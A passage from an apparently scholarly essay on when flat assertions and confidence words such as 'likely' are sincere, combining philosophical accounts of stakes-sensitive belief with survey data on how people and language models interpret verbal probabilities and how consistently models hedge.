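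Leitgeb answers the preface paradox by letting the threshold vary so that a person's beliefs stay consistent. Looseness gives a different answer. Moss imagines someone in a cinema who thinks "there are three hundred people here", sees one more person come in, and again thinks "there are three hundred people here". The two thoughts can't both be exactly true, but both are true loosely speaking. In the same way, each claim in a twenty-claim answer can be close enough to certain even though it is nearly certain that at least one is false. A speaker who asks whether all twenty can be true together has moved to a stricter standard, on which she shouldn't assert every one of them.

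### What a mistake costs

Those who let the threshold vary with the stakes can say how far it should move. Suppose that a flat statement brings a gain b if it is true and a cost k if it is false, and that saying nothing brings neither. The calculation is the one that Dorst uses for belief, except that b and k measure what happens to people and not the value of being accurate. Speaking beats silence when

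**c(p) > k / (b + k)**

The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake does as much harm as a true statement does good, 0.9 if it does 9 times as much harm, and 0.99 if it does 99 times as much. With a credence of 0.97, the woman with the salad may say "it's nut-free" if the threshold is 0.9, but not if it is 0.99.

The threshold falls when staying silent does harm. Gao lists pressures that make people settle a question sooner, including the drawbacks of having no settled view and the difficulty of getting more evidence. If a mistake is 9 times as bad as a true answer is good, the threshold is 0.9 when silence is neutral, but 0.8 when silence is as bad as a true answer is good.

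The threshold for a flat statement rises when the speaker can hedge. Suppose b is still 1 and k is still 9, so that a flat statement beats silence above a credence of 0.9. Suppose also that "it likely did" gains 0.6 when the claim is true, because it gives the listener something to go on, and loses 1 when the claim is false, because she was warned. Hedging then beats silence above 1/1.6, or about 0.63, and a flat statement beats hedging only above 8/8.4, or about 0.95.

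### Whether a wise answer is a sincere one

The formula shows when speaking benefits the speaker, which can happen for reasons unconnected with belief. Suppose a salesman earns a commission worth 4 whether or not his claim is true. With b at 1 and k at 9, his threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With a commission of 9, it falls to zero, and he expects to gain from any claim he isn't certain is false. A higher commission lowers his threshold without making him more sincere.

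Staying silent can be worthwhile for similar reasons. In one of Gao's examples, a person hears music on the radio, believes it is a Sibelius quartet, and is about to say how well it is played. Then they remember that their companion knows a great deal about music and is very critical. This shakes their conviction, and they keep quiet. Someone less easily shaken might also keep quiet without doubting that it was Sibelius. If both spoke, only the first would be saying something they no longer believed.

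To conclude that an unwise assertion is also insincere, we need a premise like Weatherson's, that a person believes a claim only if she is ready to act on it. The threshold then depends on the possible harm from relying on the claim, such as a child's allergic reaction, and not on the harm from saying it, such as a companion's scorn. On this premise, a speaker whose credence is 0.97 when the stakes require 0.99 doesn't believe the claim, so stating it flatly is insincere as well as rash. Without the premise, she may be sincere but careless.

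The premise makes no difference to "likely". Imagine a listener who acts on any encouragement, so that the penalty for a false "it likely did" is 6 instead of 1. By the same calculation, the speaker shouldn't use the word below about 0.91. But at 0.72 she would still report her confidence accurately by using it, even if saying it to this listener were unwise. So the stakes may well change the threshold for a sincere flat assertion, through their effect on belief, without changing the threshold for a sincere "likely". Psychologists have separately tested whether listeners hear "likely" as a higher chance when the outcome is grave.

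### Belief that changes with no new evidence

Matt Lutz imagines a bet that pays a penny if the sun rises tomorrow and brings eternal torment if it doesn't. No sane person would take it. On Weatherson's account, someone who receives the offer stops believing that the sun will rise, which seems wrong. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder argue more generally that if a rational person's taste in ice cream is no evidence about whether the cat is on the mat, a change in that taste shouldn't make her start or stop believing that it is.

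Clarke has a partial answer. On his model, a person's underlying state is a ranking of possibilities, and the context only determines which of them she compares. Someone who is sure that she has two hands may lose that belief, without any change in her ranking, when a sceptic asks how she knows that she isn't a brain in a vat with the same experiences, because she has no grounds for ranking that possibility lower. Clarke also says that he doesn't need to answer Ross and Schroeder directly, since they offer a rival explanation of how people act, while his argument rests on sincere assertion.

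Moss gives a fuller answer. Smith and Brown both know that Jones earns exactly $149,682. Smith is helping some Girl Scouts decide whether Jones can afford their cookies, and it is natural to say that he believes she earns $150,000. It isn't natural to say this of Brown, who is doing her taxes. But if Smith starts helping with the taxes, it would be misleading to say that this made him stop believing that she earns $150,000, because it suggests that he changed his mind about her salary. "Packing the salad made her stop believing that it was nut-free" is misleading in the same way. It suggests that she became less confident, but her confidence hadn't changed and was always high enough for her to eat the salad but too low for her to send it to school.

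This reply suits a test of sincerity better than Clarke's does. The speaker's credence stays the same, and the threshold moves because the sentence conveys something stronger when more depends on it. But stakes then no longer change what anyone fundamentally believes, which is a weaker position than Weatherson's. On Gao's view, credence falls when the stakes rise. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that credence should follow the evidence, and Gao names this as the main problem for such views. The problem needn't rule them out as accounts of sincerity, which concerns the credence a speaker actually has, reasonable or not.

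### A bar that speakers can lower

If the threshold depends on the speaker's purposes, she might choose whichever purposes suit her. A seller who wants to say flatly that a house has never flooded could tell himself that he is only making small talk.

Moss's comparison with round numbers suggests a reply. A taxpayer can't enter a rounded $150,000 on a form just because the exact figure is a nuisance to look up, since the purpose of the form sets the standard. Likewise, when a seller talks to a buyer, the purpose of the conversation sets the standard, whatever the seller tells himself. Clarke's account gives a similar result, up to a point. It makes sincerity depend on which possibilities the speaker thinks the conversation has excluded, so a seller who knows that the buyer is worried about floods can't ignore that possibility.

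The case of a seller who has never let himself think about floods is harder. Clarke says that his models don't cover a person's reasons for ignoring a possibility. If the seller ignores floods and assumes that the buyer does too, he rules out every possibility he thinks either of them is considering, so the models count him as sincere. That may be the right verdict, since he isn't hiding a doubt. His fault is then that he lacks warrant for his claim, because he had every reason to look into the matter.

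A movable threshold also makes speakers hard to check. If 72 of a forecaster's 100 flat statements come true, we can tell that something is wrong if the threshold is fixed at 0.92. If it moves with the stakes, she can say that most of the statements were casual and needed less confidence. An outsider would have to sort the statements by what was at stake in each, and usually only she knows what she thought the stakes were. Dorst and Mandelkern's number for the value of an informative answer had the same weakness.

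### The listener who can't see the stakes

Curly was sincere, but Moe took "they're open Saturdays" as news that the hours hadn't changed, which Curly couldn't vouch for. Clarke's rule judges a speaker by the conversation she thinks she is in. That is fair to Curly, but Moe could still get to the bank too late. A listener has to know which threshold a speaker applied to infer her credence from her words. If it could have been 0.5 or 0.99, he can infer little more from a flat statement than that she leans towards the claim.

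Friends can often work this out because they know what the conversation is for, but a language model often can't. It may answer the same question for someone settling a bet and for someone signing a contract, and neither has to say why they are asking. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who ask lose as much from a false answer as they gain from a true one, and that the other five lose 99 times as much. The average loss from a false answer is then (95 × 1 + 5 × 99)/100, or 5.9 times the gain, and the best single threshold for flat answers is 5.9/6.9, or about 0.86. If only one person in 100 has that much to lose, the threshold is about 0.66, and a model with credence 0.72 would give everyone a flat answer, including the person with 99 times as much to lose.

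An average threshold suits most users but gives too little warning to those who most need it, while a threshold set for the worst case would put a hedge on nearly every answer. The model can do better when the user's message shows what the answer is for, or when it can ask. Otherwise, it does best to use a word whose threshold doesn't move. A user who knows roughly what credence "likely" stands for can weigh it against the harm an error would do her, which she knows and the model doesn't. Kent attached odds to his words for much the same reason, since his readers also had decisions to make that he couldn't see. The argument for a movable threshold is therefore strongest among people who share a purpose, and weak for a speaker who answers strangers.

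### The bridge, for a quiz and for a surveyor

One user wants to know whether the bridge opened before 1930 for a quiz among friends, where a wrong answer is about as bad as a right one is good. The threshold is therefore 0.5. On the moving-threshold account, a model with credence 0.72 may say "it did", even if rewording the question lowers its credence to 0.64. The flat answer is also natural on Moss's account, because 0.72 is closer to certainty that it did than to certainty that it didn't, and a friendly quiz doesn't call for more. Clarke's account is stricter, since the model hasn't ruled out a later date.

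Another user is a surveyor who will skip an expensive inspection if the bridge opened before 1930, because the fault it detects came in with later building methods. If missing the fault would be 99 times as bad as saving the money would be good, the threshold is 0.99. At a credence of 0.72, "it did" is then insincere on all of these accounts. "It likely did" is still sincere, and it is more useful to her because she can tell from it that she should carry out the inspection.

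For stakes between those of the quiz and the inspection, a model with a credence of 0.72 may answer flatly as long as a mistake is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good. The limit is about 1.8 times at 0.64 and 4 times at 0.80. If a mistake would be three times as bad for the user as a correct answer would be good, the model could therefore say "it did" under one wording of the question and not under another.

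## How people and models read "likely" and "almost certain"

A confidence word with a steady threshold helps a stranger only if they know roughly what credence it stands for. Psychologists have studied how people interpret such words since the 1960s, usually by giving them a phrase and asking for a percentage. Computer scientists now ask language models the same question.

### The numbers people give

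*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought this might make the words suitable for an agreed code. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled earlier and later studies in which members of the public interpreted these kinds of words, mostly in connection with illness or medicines.

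| Word | Average reading | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | 84% | 79–89% | 75–93% | 20–100% |
| likely | 72% | 70–74% | 66–94% | not reported |
| probable | 70% | 67–73% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| possible | 43% | 37–50% | 37–62% | not reported |
| unlikely | 18% | 15–21% | 13–27% | 0–85% |

The narrow interval for "likely" shows how precisely the studies estimate the average, but individual answers can vary much more widely. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which answers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

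The table has no entry for "almost certain". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines four sources to get 92% for "almost certain", 85% for "very likely" and 66% for "likely". *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) uses a survey of 123 people as its standard. The survey's medians were 95% for "almost certain" and 70% for "likely", with a spread of about 11 points for each.

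Vogel and colleagues pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions, from "impossible" at 7% to "definite" at 95%. For 29 of the 35, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. This is compatible with the modest variation Mosteller and Youtz describe. People largely agree on the order of the words but much less on the numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian samples in which the order of 23 expressions was fairly stable but the percentages differed considerably.

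Translation can also change the probability a word conveys. In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022), a cross-language study that used grids of icons to represent probabilities, the French, German, Mandarin and Arabic counterparts of "likely" and "probable" corresponded to lower probabilities than the English words, in some cases below 50%. The probabilities for "almost certain" and its translations were much closer to each other.

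Even in English, people disagree about what probability "possible" conveys. Some take it to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to one half, so the average of 43% matches few people's interpretation.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, that most positive expressions lie closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. In the table, "likely" is 22 points above 50% and "unlikely" is 32 points below it. If a model has credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930, "it likely did" therefore conveys that credence almost exactly to the average reader, while "it's unlikely that it didn't" suggests about 0.82.

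### A typical value is not a threshold

These figures don't give the thresholds needed for the sincerity test. Someone who says "likely" at any credence from 0.55 to 0.90 might reasonably answer "about 72%" when a psychologist asks for one number, but her threshold is still 0.55. If we set the threshold at the average reading, we would call many ordinary uses of the word insincere.

Reagan and colleagues came closer to measuring thresholds. They asked people what number each word stood for and what range of numbers it covered. They also asked which expressions were appropriate for each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. This last question is nearly the test of sincerity, because people judge whether a word fits a given probability. The results were highly consistent across the methods and showed no difference in meaning between "probable" and "likely".

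Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person reads a given word much the same way each time, but that readings differ between people. One person might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. The fixed view could then hold for each speaker but not for the community as a whole, much as with Kent's board and "a serious possibility".

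### Common events and grave ones

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) also cites research that questions whether each person reads these words consistently, because readings depend on context. It reports that Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found in 1986 that people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the event was a common one. So "snow is likely" should suggest a higher number in January than in October.

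This is compatible with a fixed threshold, because the typical credence behind a word can rise while its threshold stays the same. If every forecaster says "likely" at any credence from 0.6 to 0.9, most who say it in January will be near the top of that range and most who say it in October near the bottom, so a sensible listener will infer a higher credence from the word in January.

Weber and Hilton (1990) asked 85 undergraduates to interpret probability words attached to diseases and side effects, some life-threatening. Ulmer and colleagues report that, once base rates were controlled, people took the words to mean a higher chance when the consequences were more severe. In a later experiment, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) found that "possible" suggested a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. The likely explanation is that speakers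 hedge more out of tact when they have bad news, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the chance is higher than the doctor is admitting.

If listeners are doing that, they are correcting for understatement. Marsili's test permits the doctor's understatement, though ICD 203 may not. The correction is a mistake when the speaker hasn't softened anything, so a model whose wording doesn't take tact into account may alarm a patient more than intended.

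The pooled health data show the opposite effect, however. Andreadis and colleagues found that people read "common" as 43% for severe events and 50% for mild ones, and "rare" as 10% and 14%. These differences are small, concern words for frequency, and may be a base-rate effect if people assume that serious side effects are less frequent than mild ones. On this evidence, a speaker can't predict whether an outcome's severity will raise or lower a given reader's estimate, so she can't correct for it by choosing a different word.

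### An outcome with many rivals

Suppose eight candidates are running for mayor. Alvarez has a 0.3 probability of winning, and the other seven have 0.1 each. Is Alvarez likely to win?

Philosophers and linguists including Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter analyse probability words using thresholds. In Ulmer and colleagues' general form, a sentence with a probability word is true if the probability of the event exceeds the word's threshold. The simplest version for "likely" has a constant threshold of 0.5 or higher, so Alvarez, whose chance is 0.3, isn't likely to win. On a rival version, an outcome is likely if it is clearly more probable than the relevant alternatives. Alvarez is then likely to win, because her chance is three times anyone else's. If she instead had a single opponent with a chance of 0.7, she would not be likely to win on the rival version, even though her own chance would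 still be 0.3.

Windschitl and Wells (1998) found that rivals do affect how people feel about their chances. Participants imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle with five other players. They were more optimistic about winning when the others held 12 to 15 tickets each than when one of them held 52, although the chance was 21/88, or about 0.24, in both cases.

This finding supports the rival version only indirectly. A person can feel more hopeful at 0.24 without thinking she is likely to win, and in the study with answers from 50% to 95%, nobody placed "likely" near 0.24. Such surveys seldom describe a set of competing outcomes, though.

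Ordinary speech gives better evidence for a cut-off. "Alvarez isn't likely to win, but she's more likely to than anyone else" makes sense, but it should be a contradiction if "likely" meant "more likely than any alternative". "She'll likely win and she'll likely lose" sounds absurd, yet on that definition both halves can be true, because she is more likely to win than any of the seven other candidates, and more likely to lose, at 0.7, than to win. Defenders of the definition can say that the set of alternatives changes halfway through the sentence, much as Holguín says that the meaning of "think" shifts with the question. But then a listener who hears only "Alvarez will likely win" has to guess which alternatives the speaker had in mind.

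For a yes-or-no question, the two versions agree if the cut-off is 0.5, because the only alternative to yes is no. They can differ when a user asks for the decade and the model's credence is 0.28 in its leading answer, the 1930s, and 0.24 in each rival. Under the rival version, "it likely opened in the 1930s" might be acceptable, depending on how big a lead that version requires, but a reader who applies the usual figure will take the model's credence to be about 0.7. "The 1930s is the most likely decade" conveys the lead without causing that error.

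### How models read the words

Language models have learned these meanings quickly. In 2022, Sileo and Moens gave models a description of a scene and two versions of a conclusion, one with a suitable probability word and one with an unsuitable one. GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, preferred the suitable version 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Two researchers who did the same task chose correctly about 90% of the time.

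Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 more recent models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the averages with the human figures from Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The models also differed most from one another on this word.

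Apart from the three fixed points, the models read the words as somewhat more probable than people do. The paper's abstract stresses this bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the detailed results show it for positive words too. The bias was about two points larger for negative words, a difference that was barely significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

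This shift makes the models' values for opposite words more symmetrical. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact mirror images, their values would add up to 100. They add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, while "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84 for people and 91 for the models. Published scales such as ICD 203 are symmetrical by design, so the models are closer to them in this respect than the public is. A reader told that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore picture a smaller risk than the word represents for the model.

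Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but made the models disagree more with one another. It also led to some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once answered 90% for "impossible". A small open model from OpenAI answered 1% for "almost certain" because it had judged how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

Petridis and colleagues used one fixed wording for each kind of question, so they can't show how much the numbers depend on the wording. The human figures are also more than 35 years old, so some of the gap could reflect a change in how people use the words.

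### From number to word and back

A model might give sensible numbers for words and still choose words badly when given a number. Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own answer and asked for the number. If 72 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 75, the error is 3 points. They ran 150 such trials with each model and averaged the errors.

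A model that ignored its input and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so anything worse is very poor. Even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few numbers. With nine evenly spaced values, each one covers a band about 11 points wide, and the numbers in a band lie on average a quarter of its width, or 2.8 points, from its middle. In general, a model that uses k values can't have an average error below 25/k.

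| Model | Distinct numbers it returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same family. Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, including Mistral-7B, whose pairing of numbers was indistinguishable from chance. The models also differed in consistency. GPT-5.4 almost always gave the same word for the same number, while the smaller Gemma 4 model gave about three different words in five tries.

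An error of 5 points would bring 0.72 back as something between 0.67 and 0.77, which counts as "likely" on all three published scales. An error of 15 could bring it back as 0.57 or 0.87, where "likely" fits only some of the scales. So the best models translate consistently between numbers and words, which they must do to keep to any threshold. The test doesn't show that people use the words the same way, since a model that called 20% "likely" and read "likely" as 20% would get a perfect score. It also doesn't show that a model uses the words this way for its own confidence, because the researchers supplied the number.

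### When the reader already has an opinion

Petridis and colleagues presented the words alone, but in practice the words are attached to claims, which a reader may have a view about. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether that view affects how the reader interprets the word. The models they tested are now old, but the problem they found is general.

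One study first used claims nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked 94 people how probable Maria thought the claim was. It tested 14 expressions this way, then put the same questions to ten models. Each answer's score was the share of people who had given the same number. Because people disagree with one another, the best possible score was 27.6%, and individual people averaged 17.6%. Seven of the ten models beat that average, with Gemini at 25.4% and GPT-4 at 24.4%, so their answers were closer to the typical human reading than an average person's were.

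The researchers then used general-knowledge claims, half true and half false. They still asked what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim should have made little difference. It made only a small difference for people. The six best models gave the same expression a number 7 points higher on average for true claims than for false ones, and for "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. With 400 further claims from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap of 6 to 17 points.

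An informal example shows how this could matter outside a test. The researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines about two studies, each of which found its conclusion "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity causes climate change, and that there is a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. It was right to doubt the second claim, but it misreported how confident the scientists were.

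A person who adjusts her reading for the base rate is using what she knows to work out what the speaker thinks, whereas these models seem to have replaced the speaker's opinion with their own. If a model did this when summarising other people's reports, a fixed scale would fail even if every author kept to it, because the number the model attached to "likely" would depend on whether it agreed with the author. Later results from Petridis and colleagues don't settle whether newer models still do this, since their questions contained no claims to agree or disagree with.

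### What a fixed scale would have to change

The three published scales match the average reader to within a few points. The public's average for "likely", 72%, is within the range on all three. "Very likely", at 84%, is within ICD 203's range but below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. "Almost certain", at 92%, is within Kent's range but slightly below ICD 203's, which starts at 95%. "Unlikely", at 18%, is within the IPCC's range but just below the other two.

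A scale that ignores how people use the words does far worse, even if it is precisely defined. The European Commission's guidelines for medicine labels reserve "common" for side effects with a probability of 1% to 10%, but Andreadis and colleagues found that the public reads it as about 59%. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% gave a number outside the official range for the word they saw.

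It is harder to get individual readers to interpret a term as defined than to get their average right. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises tests by David Budescu and colleagues of how people interpret the IPCC's terms. The probabilities readers gave for the terms agreed poorly with the IPCC's table, and giving them the table helped only slightly. Their numbers tended to be too close to the middle of the scale, too low for the strong words and too high for the words for small chances. An author with a credence of 0.95 who says "very likely" follows the IPCC's rules but may still leave readers with a noticeably lower figure.

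Readers understand a probability word better when its numerical range is printed next to it, though many still misread it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements that used ICD 203's vocabulary. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average when the statement included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", and 32% of the time when it didn't.

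On average, then, "likely" needs little reform, but a reader who wants to know what a particular speaker means by it also needs a number. Most people seem to want one. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or combined with words. A model with credence 0.72 could say that the bridge likely opened before 1930, with a chance of about 70%, but then both the word and the number have to be sincere.

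## Whose scale counts, the public's or the model's own

A model and its user can agree on the order of the confidence words and still attach different credences to them. The threshold t(w) in the test of sincerity could then be the one listeners assume or the one the speaker follows. Suppose a model says "perhaps" whenever, and only when, its credence is about 0.95. In the human ratings that Duan and colleagues pooled, "perhaps" corresponds to 48%. On its own scale the model reports its confidence accurately, but on its listeners' scale it understates that confidence by about half.

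Marsili's test forgives understatement, so "perhaps" is the easy case. More depends on the answer when a model says "almost certainly" at credences of about 0.7. With credence 0.72 that the bridge opened before 1930, it will say "it almost certainly did". Two tests now apply:

**by the speaker's scale, w is sincere only if c(p) ≥ t_own(w)**

**by the public scale, w is sincere only if c(p) ≥ t_public(w)**

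If the model never uses the phrase when its credence is below 0.65, its answer passes the first test. It fails the second test on all three published scales. The tests give different results only when the speaker's credence lies between the two thresholds.

### The case for the speaker's own scale

Sincerity concerns the speaker's own mind, so it is natural to think that a speaker's words express whatever confidence she uses them for. Suppose a mechanic says "that might be your gearbox" only when he is nearly sure. His regular customers know this and book the repair at once. A new customer would think he was unsure, but the mechanic means the same thing by the sentence as he always has, and it would be odd if his sincerity depended on who was listening.

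Variation among speakers supports the same view. People differ in how confident they must be to say "likely", so a test based on the average threshold would classify some speakers as insincere for using the word as they always have, even though they never meant to mislead anyone.

A private scale can be useful to other people if the speaker keeps to it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan, applies this argument to models. If a model always says "perhaps" when its confidence is high, the word is informative, even if people find the usage strange. Earlier studies compared models' words with how people interpret them, so they could not have detected such a scale.

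### The case for the public scale

The opposing argument is based on what the speaker expects her listener to conclude. Suppose a seller who privately uses "certainly" for any credence above 0.5 tells a buyer that the roof is certainly sound. He is following his own rule, yet hardly anyone would call him sincere, because he knows what the buyer will take the word to mean. The mechanic may also know that a new customer will misunderstand him. We forgive the mechanic more readily because his word is too weak, so a customer who believes him won't be overconfident about her gearbox.

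A speaker's own scale excuses her only while she believes that her listeners share it or can work it out. A French speaker may say "it's probable" in English at a credence of 0.5, because the French word is weaker and she thinks her listeners will understand her. She is sincere but mistaken about English. Once a colleague corrects her, she can't keep using the word that way with English listeners and claim that she means it in her own sense.

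That excuse hardly applies to a model. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested interpret confidence words much as people do, though in USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough*, GPT-4 often put "likely" at nearly four fifths where people put it at about two thirds. But a gap of that size would not make "almost certainly" a natural word for 0.72. If a model only reproduces the pattern of people's word use, without really knowing how they use words, it is unclear why its own usage should count as what it means rather than as another pattern.

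Models also mostly talk to strangers. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, observes that people generally have a shared, if fuzzy, understanding of "likely" and "probable". A new user brings that understanding to the conversation and cannot learn a different one in a few messages.

The public's scale is therefore the better guide to what confidence words mean, at least when a model uses strong ones such as "almost certainly" with strangers. A model could still be excused for using its own scale with people who have learned what it means by these words, but they can learn this only if it uses them consistently enough.

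### Looking for a scale in a model's answers

Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such habits. They put questions from 11 datasets to 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The questions ranged from school science to obscure facts about films and books. Each model had to answer briefly and hedge precisely, with at most one confidence word per sentence.

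They then estimated the model's credence in each sentence by having it answer the same question 20 more times. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each new answer was consistent with the sentence. A consistent answer counts as 0, an inconsistent one as 1 and an answer with no bearing on the sentence as 0.5. The estimated credence is 1 minus the average score. If a model says that the bridge likely opened before 1930, and 14 of the 20 new answers agree, four conflict and two have no bearing, the estimate is 1 − (4 + 1)/20, or 0.75. On 300 examples, Gemini's verdicts matched human ones 98% of the time.

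A word's value is the average estimated credence of the sentences that contain it. Liu and Cohan calculated it separately for each model and dataset, and left out any word that appeared fewer than ten times. They treated sentences without a hedge as if they shared a single word, so flat assertions also received a value.

To test whether the values are stable, they took a word's value from one set of questions and compared it with the estimated credence of each sentence containing that word in another set. If "likely" has a value of 0.75 and a new "likely" sentence has an estimated credence of 0.95, the error is 0.20. They averaged the errors over sentences, then words, then datasets. The within-task error uses new questions from the same dataset, and the cross-task error uses questions from a different one.

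They also checked whether the words keep the same order across datasets. For each pair, they ranked the shared words by value and computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Rank correlation, all sentences | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
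|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Over all 13 models, the error runs from 0.08 to 0.16 within a task and from 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. Eleven models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68, but most of this apparent stability in order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, and for Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A typical model in the study reliably separates "it did" from "it likely did", but not "likely" from "possibly".

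Even the first distinction, between flat and hedged statements, sometimes fails. On school science questions, GPT-5's flat statements had an average estimated credence of 0.74, while its answers with "most likely" averaged 0.81. A user who learned GPT-5's own scale from those questions would have to trust "it did" less than "it most likely did".

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors but, with all sentences included, the weakest rank correlation, probably because its confidence words all go with nearly the same credence. If a model's credence is about 0.9 whichever hedge it uses, predicting 0.9 every time gives small errors, but users learn nothing from its choice of word. Small errors are therefore weak evidence of a usable scale unless the words also go with different credences.

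### The same word on different questions

Liu and Cohan give Qwen3-32B's values for several words in detail. These are the averages for four of them on five of the datasets:

| Word | SimpleQA (hard facts) | PopQA (obscure people and works) | HaluEval (spotting invented content) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
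| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The words keep a rough order on most datasets, though "might" has a higher value than "likely" on SimpleQA. The kind of question usually matters more than the word. The value of "likely" differs by 0.39 between SimpleQA and SciQ, while the gap between "probably" and "possibly" on PopQA is only 0.16. So "possibly" in an answer about school science goes with much higher confidence than "likely" in an answer about a hard fact. For several other models too, the values rose and fell with the model's accuracy on each dataset.

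These averages are based on many sentences (about 300 per word and dataset for Qwen3-32B), so chance can't explain shifts this large. Other work supports this. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Eikema and colleagues found considerable inconsistencies in models' hedging vocabulary in 2025.

### The errors against the width of a band

A speaker who keeps perfectly to a fixed scale would also have some error on this measure, about a quarter of a band's width if her credences are spread evenly over it. The error would be about 0.06 for ICD 203's "likely", which is 0.25 wide, and about 0.09 for the IPCC's, which runs from 0.66 to 1. For ICD 203's "almost certain", which is 0.04 wide, it would be 0.01.

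The method adds error because 20 answers are a small sample. If a model said "likely" only at a credence of exactly 0.72, the estimates would still differ from that figure by about 0.08 on average. Errors of 0.08 to 0.16 within a task therefore do not seriously weaken the own-scale defence. A model with a steady scale and fairly wide bands could produce the lower ones.

The errors across tasks are harder to excuse. GPT-5's average error is 0.26, slightly more than the width of ICD 203's "likely" range. Suppose a user has learned from one kind of question that GPT-5's "likely" goes with a credence of 0.72. On another kind of question, an error of that size would put the credence at 0.46, which is below even odds, or at 0.98, which is "almost certain" under ICD 203. Some models do better, including Qwen3-32B at 0.13, but a model with a low average error can still shift a lot on single words,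 as Qwen3-32B does on "likely".

### What the average leaves out

Liu and Cohan measured averages for each word, which can differ between easy and hard questions even if the word's threshold stays the same. If a word's average is 0.75, using it for a sentence with a credence of 0.95 counts as an error, even though that credence meets the word's threshold. The results are therefore compatible with one fixed threshold for each word.

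They do limit how high that threshold can be, because the lowest credence behind a word can't exceed the average. If Qwen3-32B has a single threshold for "likely", it is at most 0.57. That is below the point where "likely" starts for Kent or the IPCC, and just inside ICD 203's range. The true threshold is probably a good deal lower, since the estimates for "likely" on SimpleQA typically vary by about 0.16 around their average. A user who knew the threshold would learn little from "likely" except that Qwen3-32B's credence in the claim wasn't close to zero.

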